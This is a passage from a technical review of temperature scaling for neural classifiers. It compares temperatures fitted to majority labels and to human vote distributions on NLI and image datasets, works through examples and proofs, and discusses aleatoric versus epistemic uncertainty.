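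A network's average uncertainty can match that of human votes even when the network is uncertain about the wrong items. Zhang, Gong and Choi plotted how many predictions fell at each level of entropy and found that the calibrated network's plot still didn't resemble the human one. They describe the network's plot as having "artifacts of not being confident on any examples". Their *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) reports the same mismatch.

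However, these plots are only indirect evidence about temperature scaling, because they show a different adjustment called prediction smoothing. Prediction smoothing takes a fixed amount of probability from the top class and divides it equally among all the classes. For SNLI the amount was 0.125, which turns a prediction of (1, 0, 0) into (0.917, 0.042, 0.042). This has an entropy of 0.34 nats, the lowest that any smoothed prediction can have. Temperature scaling has no such minimum, because a prediction with a wide enough logit gap keeps nearly all its confidence.

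Zhang, Gong and Choi also split one result, again for prediction smoothing, by how much people agreed. Before smoothing, the network's predictions on the SNLI pairs were closer to the votes where people agreed, but with stronger smoothing they were closer where people disagreed. This result appears only as a graph. In the same paper, they raised the amount of smoothing to 0.4, and the average fit kept improving. At that setting no prediction can have a confidence above 0.733, so on a unanimous pair even a prediction that was perfect before smoothing has at least 27% of its probability on classes that nobody chose.

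Some of the added probability also went to implausible classes. The researchers reasoned that people often hesitate between neutral and one of the other two classes, but seldom between entailment and contradiction. So they measured the average probability of the less likely of those two. It was 0.03 in the human votes, 0.02 in the original predictions and 0.06 after smoothing.

### Fitting the temperature to votes

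In *Distributed NLI*, Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021) set aside 100 items from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI, with 100 votes per item, and chose the temperature $T$ that minimized the KL divergence between the votes and the predictions. They also fitted $T$ to the majority labels of the same items, which is the usual practice. The table gives the KL divergence on the remaining items for a large version of RoBERTa.

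| Prediction | SNLI pairs | MNLI pairs | Short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.466 | 0.802 | 0.814 |
| $T$ fitted to majority labels | 0.367 | 0.370 | 0.163 |
| $T$ fitted to votes | 0.173 | 0.187 | 0.162 |
| $T$ fitted to the test items' own votes | 0.173 | 0.187 | 0.161 |
| Chance | 0.546 | 0.356 | 0.406 |
| Estimated human performance | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.037 |

On the sentence pairs, fitting to votes worked much better than fitting to majority labels. Dogah also found that fitting to votes gave better Brier scores in all nine combinations of network and dataset. The improvement was 0.002 to 0.003 on CIFAR-10H photographs and 0.045 to 0.134 on ChaosNLI.

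Fitting $T$ to the test items' own votes barely improved on fitting it to 100 other items, so no other single temperature would have reduced the divergence much further. The remaining divergence was still over four times the estimated human level. On the MNLI pairs and the stories, the original network scored worse than chance, so it could make large early gains just by becoming less confident.

The network overstated disagreement even with $T$ fitted to votes. Zhou and colleagues plotted the entropies of its predictions from lowest to highest and did the same for the human votes. The recalibrated network's curve was above the human one, while the curves for the original network and two other methods were below it.

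The mathematics of the fit explains the average excess. As with majority labels, the average entropy of the predictions equals the average loss at the best $T$, but here the loss is the entropy of the votes plus the KL divergence. With bars for averages over the items used for fitting,

$$\overline{H(p)} = \overline{H(h)} + \overline{\text{KL}(h\,\|\,p)}$$

The predictions therefore have more entropy than the votes by exactly the remaining divergence, which is about 0.17 nats per pair on SNLI. The excess disappears only if the predictions match the votes perfectly. The equation doesn't determine how the excess is spread across items, so clear items may have more or less than their share.

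Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a recalibrated network assigned too much probability to a label that almost nobody chose. One sentence says that a law professor began her career as a clerk to a federal judge, and the other says that her career benefited from it. People voted 33% for entailment, 66% for neutral and 1% for contradiction, while the network gave 31%, 59% and 10%. The researchers report that errors like this were common.

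### What happened to individual predictions at a temperature of 2.0

Baan and colleagues examined how the errors were distributed across items. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI and tested it on the 1,514 SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, averaging over three training runs. They set $T$ to 2.0, the value that gave the lowest ECE on the test pairs themselves, to show the most that temperature scaling could achieve.

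| Measure | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Average total variation distance from the votes | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Average size of the entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Average entropy error, with its sign | −0.26 | +0.12 |

ECE fell by nearly 80%, but the distance from the votes fell by only about 15%. ECE is a poor measure of how well predictions match the votes here, since predictions identical to the votes would have an ECE of 0.25.

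Temperature scaling changed the average distance only slightly, but the histograms of the distances show fewer pairs with very large errors after scaling, and also fewer pairs on which the prediction matched the votes almost exactly. Baan and colleagues concluded that temperature scaling improves the worst predictions while making well-matched ones worse. They found a similar pattern on the MNLI pairs, which came from different kinds of text than the training data.

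An entropy error is the prediction's entropy minus that of the votes, so a negative value means the network is too certain. The last two rows of the table can be combined to separate shortfalls in entropy from excesses. Before scaling, the network was mostly too certain, with an average shortfall of 0.28 per pair and an average excess of 0.02. After scaling, it was mostly too uncertain, with a shortfall of about 0.05 and an excess of about 0.17.

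Some of the new uncertainty came from probability that scaling moved to the class the network ranked third. People's third most popular class rarely gets many votes, but the network's third-ranked class often had a substantial probability after scaling. At $T = 2$, every ratio between two probabilities becomes its square root, so a class that was a hundredth as probable as the top class becomes a tenth as probable, whether or not anyone would choose it.

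To judge how large these errors were, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes for each pair and treated their shares as a prediction. This is about as close to the full vote as a classifier could realistically get. They drew two such samples, and the KL divergence between the resulting histograms of errors was 0.004. The divergence between the first sample's histogram and the network's was 0.688 before temperature scaling and still 0.611 after it.

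### How an average can improve while the best matches get worse

For example, suppose a network gives logits of 4, 1 and 0 to both the unanimous marathon pair and the evenly split pair from earlier. Raising $T$ from 1 to 2 then lowers the probability of entailment from 0.936 to 0.736 on both.

| | Unanimous pair | Split pair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance, $T = 1$ | 0.064 | 0.596 | 0.330 |
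| Total variation distance, $T = 2$ | 0.264 | 0.396 | 0.330 |
| KL divergence, $T = 1$ | 0.066 | 1.288 | 0.677 |
| KL divergence, $T = 2$ | 0.306 | 0.368 | 0.337 |

Total variation distance rises by 0.20 for the unanimous pair and falls by 0.20 for the split pair, so the average stays the same. The change across a whole dataset therefore depends on its mix of items. The average distance falls from 0.46 to 0.36 if there are three split pairs for every unanimous one, but rises from 0.20 to 0.30 if there are three unanimous pairs for every split one.

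KL divergence is much more favourable to flattening, because it heavily penalises a prediction near zero for a class that people choose. In the even mix, the average divergence falls by half, although the divergence on the unanimous pair more than quadruples. With three unanimous pairs for every split one, the average still falls from 0.37 to 0.32, even though three quarters of the items get worse. This helps explain why Zhang, Gong and Choi found large improvements in KL divergence, as did Zhou and colleagues, while Baan and colleagues found a small improvement in total variation distance.

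### Visual questions, where calibration sharpened the predictions

In visual question answering, a network answers a written question about a photograph. Lan, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement*, used a dataset in which ten people had answered each question and said whether they were confident (yes, maybe or no). They tested two networks and gave each the temperature with the lowest ECE. For BEiT3, the more accurate one, ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.039, but the average total variation distance from the human responses rose from 0.436 to 0.488, and KL divergence rose from 1.70 to 3.23. For the older network, LXMERT, the best $T$ was 1.05 and little changed.

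Calibrating BEiT3 for accuracy moved its predictions further from the human votes, but the best temperature was 0.6, which sharpens predictions rather than flattening them. The scoring rule probably contributed. An answer gets full marks if at least three of the ten people gave it, so a network can get full marks for an answer that most people didn't choose. Matching confidence to accuracy scored this way pushes confidence above the share of people who agree. When Lan and colleagues raised $T$ to 2.0, the distance from the human votes fell to 0.340.

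Lan and colleagues also split the questions into three equal groups by how confident people said they were. At $T = 2.0$, BEiT3 moved closer to the human responses in every group, including the one where people were most confident (from 0.455 to 0.371). There are two reasons to doubt that this shows flattening helps on clear items. First, even in the most confident group, people gave an average of three different answers per question. Second, Lan and colleagues weighted each answer by the average confidence of the people who gave it, regardless of how many gave it, so the human distribution is not a share of votes. If eight people answer "green", one "yellow" and one "blue", and all are equally confident, each answer gets a third of the weight, and a flat prediction scores well.

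### How large is the effect on clear items?

When the network correctly classifies a unanimous item, any $T$ above 1 moves its prediction further from the votes, because the distance is 1 minus the confidence and such a $T$ lowers the confidence. This can be shown without an experiment, but the size of the effect has to be measured, and none of these experiments reports confidence on unanimous items before and after temperature scaling.

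The histograms from Baan and colleagues come closest to showing the loss of good matches, but they don't separate pairs by how much people agreed, so some of the lost matches may have been on mildly ambiguous pairs that the network happened to get right. ChaosNLI also contains relatively few clear pairs, because its creators selected contested ones.

That selection also affects the temperature. For the network that Wang and colleagues tested, the best $T$ was 1.2 on ordinary SNLI pairs and 2.0 on the contested ones. For MNLI, the values were 1.5 and 4.0. Confidence in the marathon prediction falls from 0.936 to 0.895 at $T = 1.2$ and to 0.736 at $T = 2.0$. An engineer who fits the temperature on ordinary data would therefore usually flatten predictions on clear items much less than the ChaosNLI experiments did.

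On the ordinary pairs, the best temperatures lowered the network's average confidence from 0.945 to 0.927 on SNLI and from 0.923 to 0.868 on MNLI. These averages are only a rough guide to the effect on pairs people agree about, because they include some contested pairs and some wrong answers. On CIFAR-10H, Tao and colleagues found that the average gap between confidence and votes after scaling was about 2 percentage points on nearly unanimous photographs and about 18 on the most ambiguous ones. They don't give matching figures from before scaling.

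Data on more subjective tasks may contain too few clear items to show how calibration affects them. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied how severe people judged online bullying to be. They found that calibrating an existing network to the annotators' votes gave most of the benefit of retraining the network on those votes. All five annotators chose the same severity for only 392 of the 9,553 comments, so the average result mostly describes comments on which people disagreed.

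## Does the same method leave ambiguous items too confident?

Temperature scaling can flatten the predictions on clear items and still leave ambiguous ones too confident. In the earlier two-group example, confidence on the ambiguous items fell only to 85%, although just 60% of those predictions matched the label. This happens partly because all items share one temperature, and partly because a majority vote turns a 60–40 split into a single correct answer. When scored against that answer, a network that predicts the majority class with 98% confidence looks slightly underconfident, even though its confidence is 38 points above the share of people who chose that class.

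### Majority labels pull the temperature down

Tao and colleagues state this as a proposition about a group of ambiguous items. They assume that the majority label is the same class for every item in the group, that a share $q < 1$ of annotators choose it, and that the network already gives it a probability above $q$. When $T$ is fitted to majority labels, the loss on these items keeps falling as the network gets more confident, so the items pull $T$ down. When $T$ is fitted to the votes, the loss is lowest when the network gives the majority class a probability of about $q$, so the items pull $T$ up. Majority labels therefore give a lower temperature than votes do.

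According to the proof, the unambiguous items provide the upward pull that keeps $T$ from falling to zero. But correct predictions on these items also pull $T$ down, so the upward pull must come from mistakes.

The pooled balance from the derivation of temperature scaling gives the same ordering with fewer assumptions. With $h_{ik}$ for the share of annotators who choose class $k$ on item $i$, the temperature fitted to votes satisfies

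$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h_{ik}\, z_{ik} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}(T)\, z_{ik}$$

For majority labels, the left side is the average logit of the majority class. The right side falls as $T$ rises, so the set of labels with the smaller left side gives a higher temperature. When the network's top class is also the majority class, every vote for another class lowers the left side, so fitting to the votes gives a higher $T$ than fitting to the majority labels.

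When the network prefers a minority class, the votes raise the left side instead. If there are two classes and every ambiguous item has the same logit gap and vote split, the two effects cancel when the network matches the majority on exactly half of these items. The votes raise the fitted temperature if the network matches the majority on more than half, and lower it if the network matches on fewer.

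Suppose the network in the two-group example picks the majority class on all 20 ambiguous items, and people split 60 to 40 on each. The network now makes no mistakes against the majority labels, so fitting to those labels pushes $T$ towards zero and every confidence towards 1. Fitting to the votes still gives a $T$ of 2.32.

A network trained on Tao and colleagues' artificial three-cluster dataset shows the effect. Annotators agree on two of the clusters and split 70 to 30 on the middle one. Measured against majority labels, the network was underconfident before scaling, so the fitted $T$ was only 0.62.

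Measuring calibration against people's votes requires a different version of ECE. Tao and colleagues draw one label per item at random, in proportion to the votes, compute ECE against the drawn labels, and average the result over 100 draws. Predictions identical to the vote shares would have an average ECE close to zero.

| Calibration method | ECE against majority labels | ECE against sampled labels |
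|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. All three methods improved calibration against majority labels and worsened it against sampled ones, with most of the remaining error in the middle cluster. If the clusters are equally large, a classifier that was certain of every majority label would match about 90% of the sampled labels, so its ECE would be about 10%. All three methods had an ECE close to this.

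The same conflict can arise with real votes. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) calibrated one emotion classifier against majority labels. This cut its ECE from 0.193 to 0.079 but moved its predictions further from the votes.

### Temperatures fitted to majority labels and to votes

Tao and colleagues also compared the two ways of fitting on CIFAR-10H and on the sentence pairs in ChaosNLI. They fitted both temperatures on the same half of each dataset and tested on the other half. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are image classifiers, and DeBERTa is another successor to BERT. All ECE values in the table are calculated against sampled labels.

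| Network and dataset | ECE, no scaling | ECE, $T$ fitted to majority labels | ECE, $T$ fitted to votes | Brier score, majority labels | Brier score, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10H | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.51% | 0.112 | 0.110 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10H | 4.99% | 4.48% | 0.85% | 0.106 | 0.102 |
| RoBERTa, ChaosNLI | 27.79% | 10.55% | 3.22% | 0.537 | 0.520 |
| DeBERTa, ChaosNLI | 35.97% | 11.63% | 3.45% | 0.549 | 0.529 |

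Fitting to votes instead of majority labels raised the temperature from 2.03 to 3.18 for ResNet-50, from 2.04 to 3.07 for ViT-B/16 and from 3.81 to 5.28 for DeBERTa. In all four rows, the majority-label fit did better than the original network but much worse than the vote fit. The artificial dataset is therefore an extreme case. These networks were overconfident even when judged against majority labels, so both fits raised $T$ above 1.

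Bisharat and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their cyberbullying data. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels cut the Brier score against the votes from 0.294 to 0.182. Five votes are only a sample of what people think, so they estimated that even a perfect model would score 0.069. Temperature scaling therefore achieved about half of the possible improvement.

The majority-label fit had about the same ECE whether Tao and colleagues used 5% of the calibration items or all of them. More flexible calibrators fitted to the same labels did no better.

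The problem is that a majority vote removes the disagreement between people, not that each item has only one label. Tao and colleagues also fitted $T$ for ResNet-50 to one randomly chosen vote per photograph. The temperature averaged 3.17 over five runs, almost the same as with all the votes, and ECE was 1.53%. A random vote falls on a minority class as often as people choose that class, so over thousands of items the single votes contain about as much disagreement as the full distributions.

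They report that using votes gave a higher temperature in every setting they tested, including four with photographs of skin conditions. The votes in those four were simulated from a table of how often dermatologists would confuse each pair of conditions. This makes every image of a given condition equally ambiguous, so the results provide little evidence about differences between clear and ambiguous images of one condition.

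### How much of the gap comes from the labels?

Dogah's experiments cover three sizes of image classifier on CIFAR-10H and three BERT-type language models on each of ChaosNLI's two groups of sentence pairs. The temperature fitted to votes was higher in all nine cases, by a factor of about 1.3 on photographs and 2.2 to 3.5 on sentence pairs. The Brier score also improved much more on sentence pairs than on photographs.

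Dogah attributes the difference to greater ambiguity in language, but the study's design probably exaggerates that difference. The majority-label temperature came from a separate validation set, while the vote-fitted temperature came from half of the test set. So for language, only the vote-fitted temperature was fitted to ChaosNLI's unusually contested pairs. Wang and colleagues had found that contested pairs need a higher temperature than ordinary ones even when both fits use majority labels.

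Dogah's results point to this problem. In five of the six language cases, the vote-fitted temperature also gave a lower ECE against *majority* labels. For the smallest model on the MNLI pairs, that ECE was 0.241 with the majority-label temperature and 0.041 with the vote-fitted one. The majority-label temperature was therefore too low for these pairs, whether judged against majority labels or votes. The comparison by Tao and colleagues and the earlier one by Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem because each team fitted both temperatures to the same items.

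All three language models were also inaccurate on MNLI, matching the majority label on only 50% to 53% of the pairs, and the largest matched it on 53% of the SNLI pairs. Dogah calls the MNLI results near chance, although random guessing among three classes would be right 33% of the time. A flat prediction matches divided votes fairly well whatever the model has learned, so a high temperature can bring a weak model's predictions much closer to the votes even if the model doesn't identify which pairs are ambiguous.

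The results don't show whether larger models have larger gaps. On the SNLI pairs, the gap in Brier score rose with model size from 0.045 to 0.053, but on the MNLI pairs it fell from 0.134 to 0.074. Dogah treats the MNLI result as inconclusive because of the low accuracy.

Dogah chose the vote-fitted temperature to minimise the Brier score itself, so the size of the gap is more surprising than its existence. Isotonic regression produced similar gaps in all nine cases, from 0.002 on photographs to 0.136 on sentence pairs. Majority labels therefore limit other calibration methods too.

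### Why the error grows with disagreement

Tao and colleagues also argue that a fit to majority labels leaves a gap between confidence and the share of people choosing the majority class, and that this gap grows with the entropy of the votes. Their proof assumes that confidence is about the same at every level of disagreement, while that share falls as entropy rises. If confidence stays at 0.98, for example, the gap is 0.08 when 90% of people agree and 0.38 when 60% do.

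Their measurements broadly fit this, including the rise from about 2 to 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10H. On ChaosNLI, DeBERTa's gap stayed between 19 and 25 points and was largest on the pairs people disagreed on most.

The proof doesn't quite hold for the clearest items because it requires confidence to be above the share of people who agree, which is impossible on a unanimous item. A prediction with a confidence of 0.95 has a gap of 0.05 when everyone agrees, zero when 95% agree, and 0.35 when 60% agree. The gap therefore shrinks before it grows as agreement falls, although the initial decrease is small when confidence on clear items is close to 1.

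The error also changes direction. When the network classifies a unanimous photograph correctly, any error in its confidence is underconfidence, whereas on a divided photograph the error is usually overconfidence. The plot by Tao and colleagues shows only the error's size, so underconfidence and overconfidence appear as one rising curve.

The assumption of constant confidence is also doubtful, since networks are often less confident on items that people disagree about. Tao and colleagues say that the gap would grow even faster if the assumption were violated, but this is true only if confidence rises with disagreement. If confidence falls, the gap grows more slowly, or not at all if confidence falls as fast as agreement.

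### Correcting ambiguous items makes clear ones flatter

Fitting to votes raises the temperature, which reduces overconfidence on ambiguous items but also lowers confidence on clear ones. Suppose a network sorts photographs into ten classes, and on a clear photograph its top logit is 12 while the other nine are all zero. Its confidence is 0.9999 before scaling. At a temperature of 2.03, the value fitted to majority labels for ResNet-50, its confidence falls to 0.976. At 3.18, the value fitted to votes, it falls to 0.829. If everyone agrees on the photograph, fitting to votes instead of majority labels has raised the probability on the wrong classes from 2% to 17%, even though it matches human votes better overall.

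The tied rivals exaggerate the drop, because each of the nine has an equal share of the remaining probability. If one rival has a logit of zero and the rest are far lower, the confidence is 0.997 at the lower temperature and 0.978 at the higher one. Real networks usually fall somewhere between these cases. A lead of 12 is not unusual. In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10 whose highest logit averaged 14.6 on the training images, compared with 0.4 for the second highest.

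The Brier score improved much less than ECE when Tao and colleagues switched to votes. For ResNet-50, ECE fell from 4.29% to 1.51%, while the Brier score fell only from 0.112 to 0.110. This is partly because the Brier score squares errors, and the square of a 4.29-point gap is about 0.002.

ECE can also fall without much improvement in individual predictions, because overconfidence on ambiguous items and underconfidence on clear ones cancel out when the items share a bin. Both errors still add to the Brier score.

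Tao and colleagues give a Brier score formula that compares predictions with vote shares, but they probably compared predictions with sampled labels. Their ChaosNLI scores are above 0.5, whereas Dogah's smaller models scored between 0.14 and 0.32 on the same dataset. Using sampled labels could explain the gap, because it adds a fixed amount to the score for the disagreement among voters. This amount doesn't depend on the temperature, so the improvement of 0.002 is the same either way.

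Tao and colleagues argue that the conflict between the two targets rarely matters in practice, because majority labels match the votes when an item is unambiguous. That holds if every item in the dataset is clear, but in a mixed dataset the ambiguous items also affect the temperature applied to the clear ones.

They suggest that users who need good calibration against majority labels fit to the votes first and then apply ordinary temperature scaling to the result. With a single temperature, the second step undoes the first. If the vote fit divides the logits by 3.18, the second fit will divide them by about 0.64, so overall they are divided by the original 2.03.

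Bisharat and colleagues report a case where the largest errors were on unanimous items. The Brier score was 0.32 to 0.34 on comments where all five annotators chose the same severity, and 0.06 to 0.07 where they split 3 to 2. The researchers explain that a model fitted to votes rarely predicts near-certainty, so it is too cautious when the annotators are certain.

Many of the unanimous comments may not be clear. Their high error could come largely from chance agreement among annotators, rather than from temperature scaling making the model too uncertain about clear items. If people split 50, 40 and 10% among the three severity levels on every comment, five random annotators would all agree about 4% of the time, which is about the share of comments that were unanimous. A model that predicted this split exactly would have a Brier score of 0.42 on a comment where all five happened to choose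 the most popular level.

### When even the best temperature fails

Fitting to votes finds a better temperature, but every temperature only rescales the same logits. Chidambaram and Ge proved that this can leave a large error even with the $T$ that minimises the average KL divergence from the true distribution to the prediction. Finding that $T$ requires the true probabilities, which are not available in practice.

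In their simplest example, each class covers an interval of length 1 on a number line, with its items spread evenly along it. The classes overlap in pairs. With ten classes and an overlap of one half, the first class runs from 0 to 1, the second runs from 0.5 to 1.5, and the next pair starts at 10. An item at 0.3 can only belong to the first class. An item at 0.7 is equally likely to belong to either of the first two, and can't belong to the other eight.

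The network in the theorem has fitted every training label with high confidence. Where the two classes overlap, their training items are mixed together, so the network confidently predicts whichever class it learned for the training items near a new item. The correct prediction would give each class a probability of one half.

To work this through, suppose the top logit has the same lead everywhere and the other nine logits are tied. At any temperature, every item then has the same confidence $p$, and each of the other classes gets $(1-p)/9$. Half of all items lie in an overlap, so the average divergence is

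$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[-\ln p\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[-\ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-p}{9}\right]$$

The first bracket is the divergence on a clear item, and the second is the divergence on an item in the overlap. The average is lowest at $p = 0.75$. With a lead of 12, a temperature of 3.64 gives this value.

| | Clear item | Item in the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 1 for one class | 0.5 for each of two classes |
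| Probability of the top class at the best $T$ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Probability of the second plausible class | – | 0.03 |
| Total probability of impossible classes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| KL divergence | 0.29 | 1.24 |

Both errors remain at the best possible temperature. For the clear item, the classifier gives a quarter of the probability to classes the item can't belong to. For the ambiguous item, it is still too confident in one class and gives the other plausible class no more probability than each of the eight impossible ones. Raising $T$ further would lower the top probability towards 0.5, but only a ninth of the probability removed would go to the other plausible class.

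The problem gets worse with more classes. If the paired intervals overlap completely, the best $p$ is 0.5 and the divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(K-1)$, which is 1.10 for 10 classes and 3.45 for 1,000. Giving every class the same probability results in a divergence of $\ln(K/2)$, or 1.61 and 6.21. Chidambaram and Ge describe temperature scaling as asymptotically no better than random. In this example, that means both divergences grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of classes, although the scaled network's is still smaller.

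The general theorem covers data with any number of dimensions. It assumes many classes of roughly equal size, a constant share of which overlap with a few others, and a training set much larger than the number of classes. It also assumes that the network gives each training label a logit more than $\ln K$ above the others, keeps those other logits within a fixed distance of each other, and changes its predictions only slightly near the training items. The average divergence is then at least proportional to $(s - 1/K)\ln K$, where $s$ is the minimum share of an overlapping class's items that lie in the overlap.

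The experiments in the same paper are weaker evidence. Chidambaram and Ge trained networks to separate two overlapping clouds of points and then applied temperature scaling. As the overlap grew, the NLL on test data rose from 0.26 to 3.73 and then 4.30. But a very high temperature would give each class a probability of about one half, with an NLL of 0.69. The fitted temperatures must have been far from the best ones, probably because the search for them stopped too early. The CIFAR-10 results have the same problem. With a quarter of the training labels changed, the NLL after scaling was 3.21, while equal probabilities for all ten classes would give 2.30.

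How far the theorem applies to real classifiers depends largely on its condition about the other logits. Many networks give the second plausible class a higher logit than the implausible ones, and raising the temperature then gives it more probability than any of them. If the ten logits are 12, 8 and eight zeros, a temperature of 3.18 gives the second class 19% of the probability, compared with 2% when all nine rivals are tied. The eight implausible classes still share 12%. On the sentences about the law professor, Zhou and colleagues' network likewise came close to the votes on the two plausible classes but gave too much probability to the third.

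## Is the added uncertainty an error, or a fair statement of the model's chance of being wrong?

In the ten-class example, fitting the temperature to votes left 17% of the probability on wrong classes for a photograph that everyone labels the same way. Whether that 17% is an error depends on what the probability is meant to describe. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, distinguish two readings. A confidence of 0.83 can mean that the model is right on 83% of such predictions, or that 83% of people would choose that class for this item. The usual explanation of calibration, that an event with a 70% probability should happen 70% of the time, fits both readings, because the "event" can be a correct prediction or an annotator's choice.

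The reading about the model needs to hold only on average, over all predictions with the same confidence. The reading about people has to hold for every item $x$ and every class $k$:

$$\Pr(Y = k \mid X = x) = p_k(x)$$

### A model can be unsure where people are not

Suppose 100 photographs each show a cat or a dog, and all the annotators agree on every one. A classifier labels 92 correctly, and its scores don't help identify the eight errors. The table compares three confidence levels it could give to all 100 predictions.

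| Confidence | ECE | Average NLL | Brier score against votes | Total variation distance from votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0 | 0.279 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.378 | 0.157 | 0.088 |
| 1.00 | 0.08 | infinite | 0.160 | 0.080 |

If a classifier is right on 92% of the items on which annotators all agree, its calibrated confidence on those items is 0.92 rather than 1. A confidence of 0.92 also gets a better Brier score than 1, even when the score compares predictions with the annotators' votes. So a classifier whose confidence can't separate its correct predictions from its wrong ones should stay below 1, even if its only purpose is to predict what people would choose.

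Total variation distance favours 1, because the gain from being exactly right on 92 photographs outweighs the loss from being completely wrong on eight. Baan and colleagues used this distance in their 2022 temperature-scaling experiment and called it a proper scoring rule. A predictor given the true vote shares does score best by reporting them, but one that has to give the same answer to items it can't tell apart scores better by being overconfident. Some of the near-perfect matches may therefore have disappeared after scaling because the model was reporting a real risk of error.

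The objection to 0.92 is that, as a share of people, it is wrong for all 100 photographs. It implies that about one person in twelve would choose the other animal, when nobody would.

A stronger objection applies if the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose 60 of the photographs show animals in daylight and 40 show them at dusk. The classifier gets all 60 daylight photographs right, but only 32 of the 40 at dusk. A confidence of 0.92 is now too low for the daylight photographs on both readings, since people agree on them and the classifier classifies them all correctly. Changing the confidence to 1 for the daylight photographs and 0.80 for the dusk ones keeps ECE at zero and lowers the average NLL from 0.279 to 0.200.

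Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this kind of hidden error. They describe a calibrated cancer-risk score of 0.6 that covers one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. The loss on any set of predictions has three parts:

- calibration loss, from confidence that doesn't match the average outcome
- grouping loss, from giving the same score to items with different true probabilities
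- irreducible loss, from outcomes that remain uncertain even with full knowledge of the item

If everyone agrees on an item, its irreducible loss is zero. The calibrated classifier's entire loss of 0.279 is therefore grouping loss, and separating daylight from dusk accounts for 0.079 of it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a minimum for the grouping loss in the same way, by dividing predictions with equal confidence into regions and comparing the outcomes. They found grouping loss in existing image and language networks, notably on data that differed from the training data.

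In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) explain that a fair complaint about a forecast has to concern a group that someone could have identified from the data before seeing the outcomes. It is therefore unfair to collect the 92 correct photographs afterwards and complain that the classifier should have been certain about them. Similarly, if a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and it rains on eight, the forecasts for the two dry days were not too high, because nothing distinguished those days in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose multicalibration, which requires calibration within every sufficiently large group in a chosen collection, such as all the groups that a small decision tree can pick out.

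### Uncertainty in the item and in the model

Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from the item and epistemic when it comes from the model's limited knowledge. The cat and dog photographs involve only epistemic uncertainty. In another set of 100 photographs, 8% of people might disagree with the majority about each one, while the classifier always picks the majority class. The uncertainty there is all aleatoric, but the right confidence is again 0.92.

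A single softmax output can't show which case applies, because it contains only one probability per class and no record of where the spread came from. Ordinary training doesn't separate the two cases either. With one randomly chosen annotator's label per photograph, about 92 of the 100 labels match the prediction in both sets, so the same output minimises the loss for both.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses X-rays to show that two labels per item can separate the cases. In its example, a model gives a 50% chance that a patient needs a cast. Either the scans with this prediction are ambiguous, or half clearly show that a cast is needed, half clearly show that it isn't, and the model can't tell the two kinds apart. A second doctor's independent opinion would differ from the first on half of the ambiguous scans and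 on none of the clear ones. In the photograph example, two annotators would disagree on 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or 14.7%, of the ambiguous set and never on the clear set.

The same distinction has a standard formula. Let $q$ be the true label distribution of an item, and let $\bar q$ be the average of $q$ over all the items that receive the same prediction. For a calibrated model, $\bar q$ is the prediction itself, and

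$$H(\bar q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(q)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar q) - \mathbb{E}[H(q)]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The total uncertainty is 0.279 nats for both sets of photographs. On the clear set, all of it is epistemic because each $H(q)$ is zero. On the ambiguous set, all of it is aleatoric because every item has the same $q$.

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) use pairs of labels to train a network to estimate how far its probabilities may be from the true ones. The network predicts one annotator's label, then predicts a second annotator's label after seeing the first. If the first label improves the second prediction, the network's original prediction lacked some information about the item. If the network gives a class probability $p$ at first, and $p'$ after seeing that one annotator chose it, the estimated variance of the true probability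 is $p(p' - p)$. On the clear photographs, $p'$ is 1 and the variance is 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.074. On the ambiguous ones, $p'$ stays at 0.92 and the variance is zero. In tests on CIFAR-10H, these estimates were better calibrated than those from a variety of existing methods. But the method needs a second independent label, which doesn't exist for outcomes that happen once, such as whether a patient recovers.

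Several researchers have recently challenged the aleatoric–epistemic distinction. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the usual measure of it. By definition, uncertainty is epistemic if more training data would remove it. The measure is the epistemic term in the formula above. Young's counterexample has two types of input, A and B. One hidden coin toss fixes the label of every B input, while the label of each A input is a separate coin toss. If the training data contains only A inputs, it never reveals the hidden toss, so the prediction for B stays at 50%. The measure counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic, even though more of the same data would never reduce it. A single labelled B input would remove it. Similarly, a classifier that makes mistakes on photographs taken at dusk might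 keep making them however many daylight photographs it is trained on.

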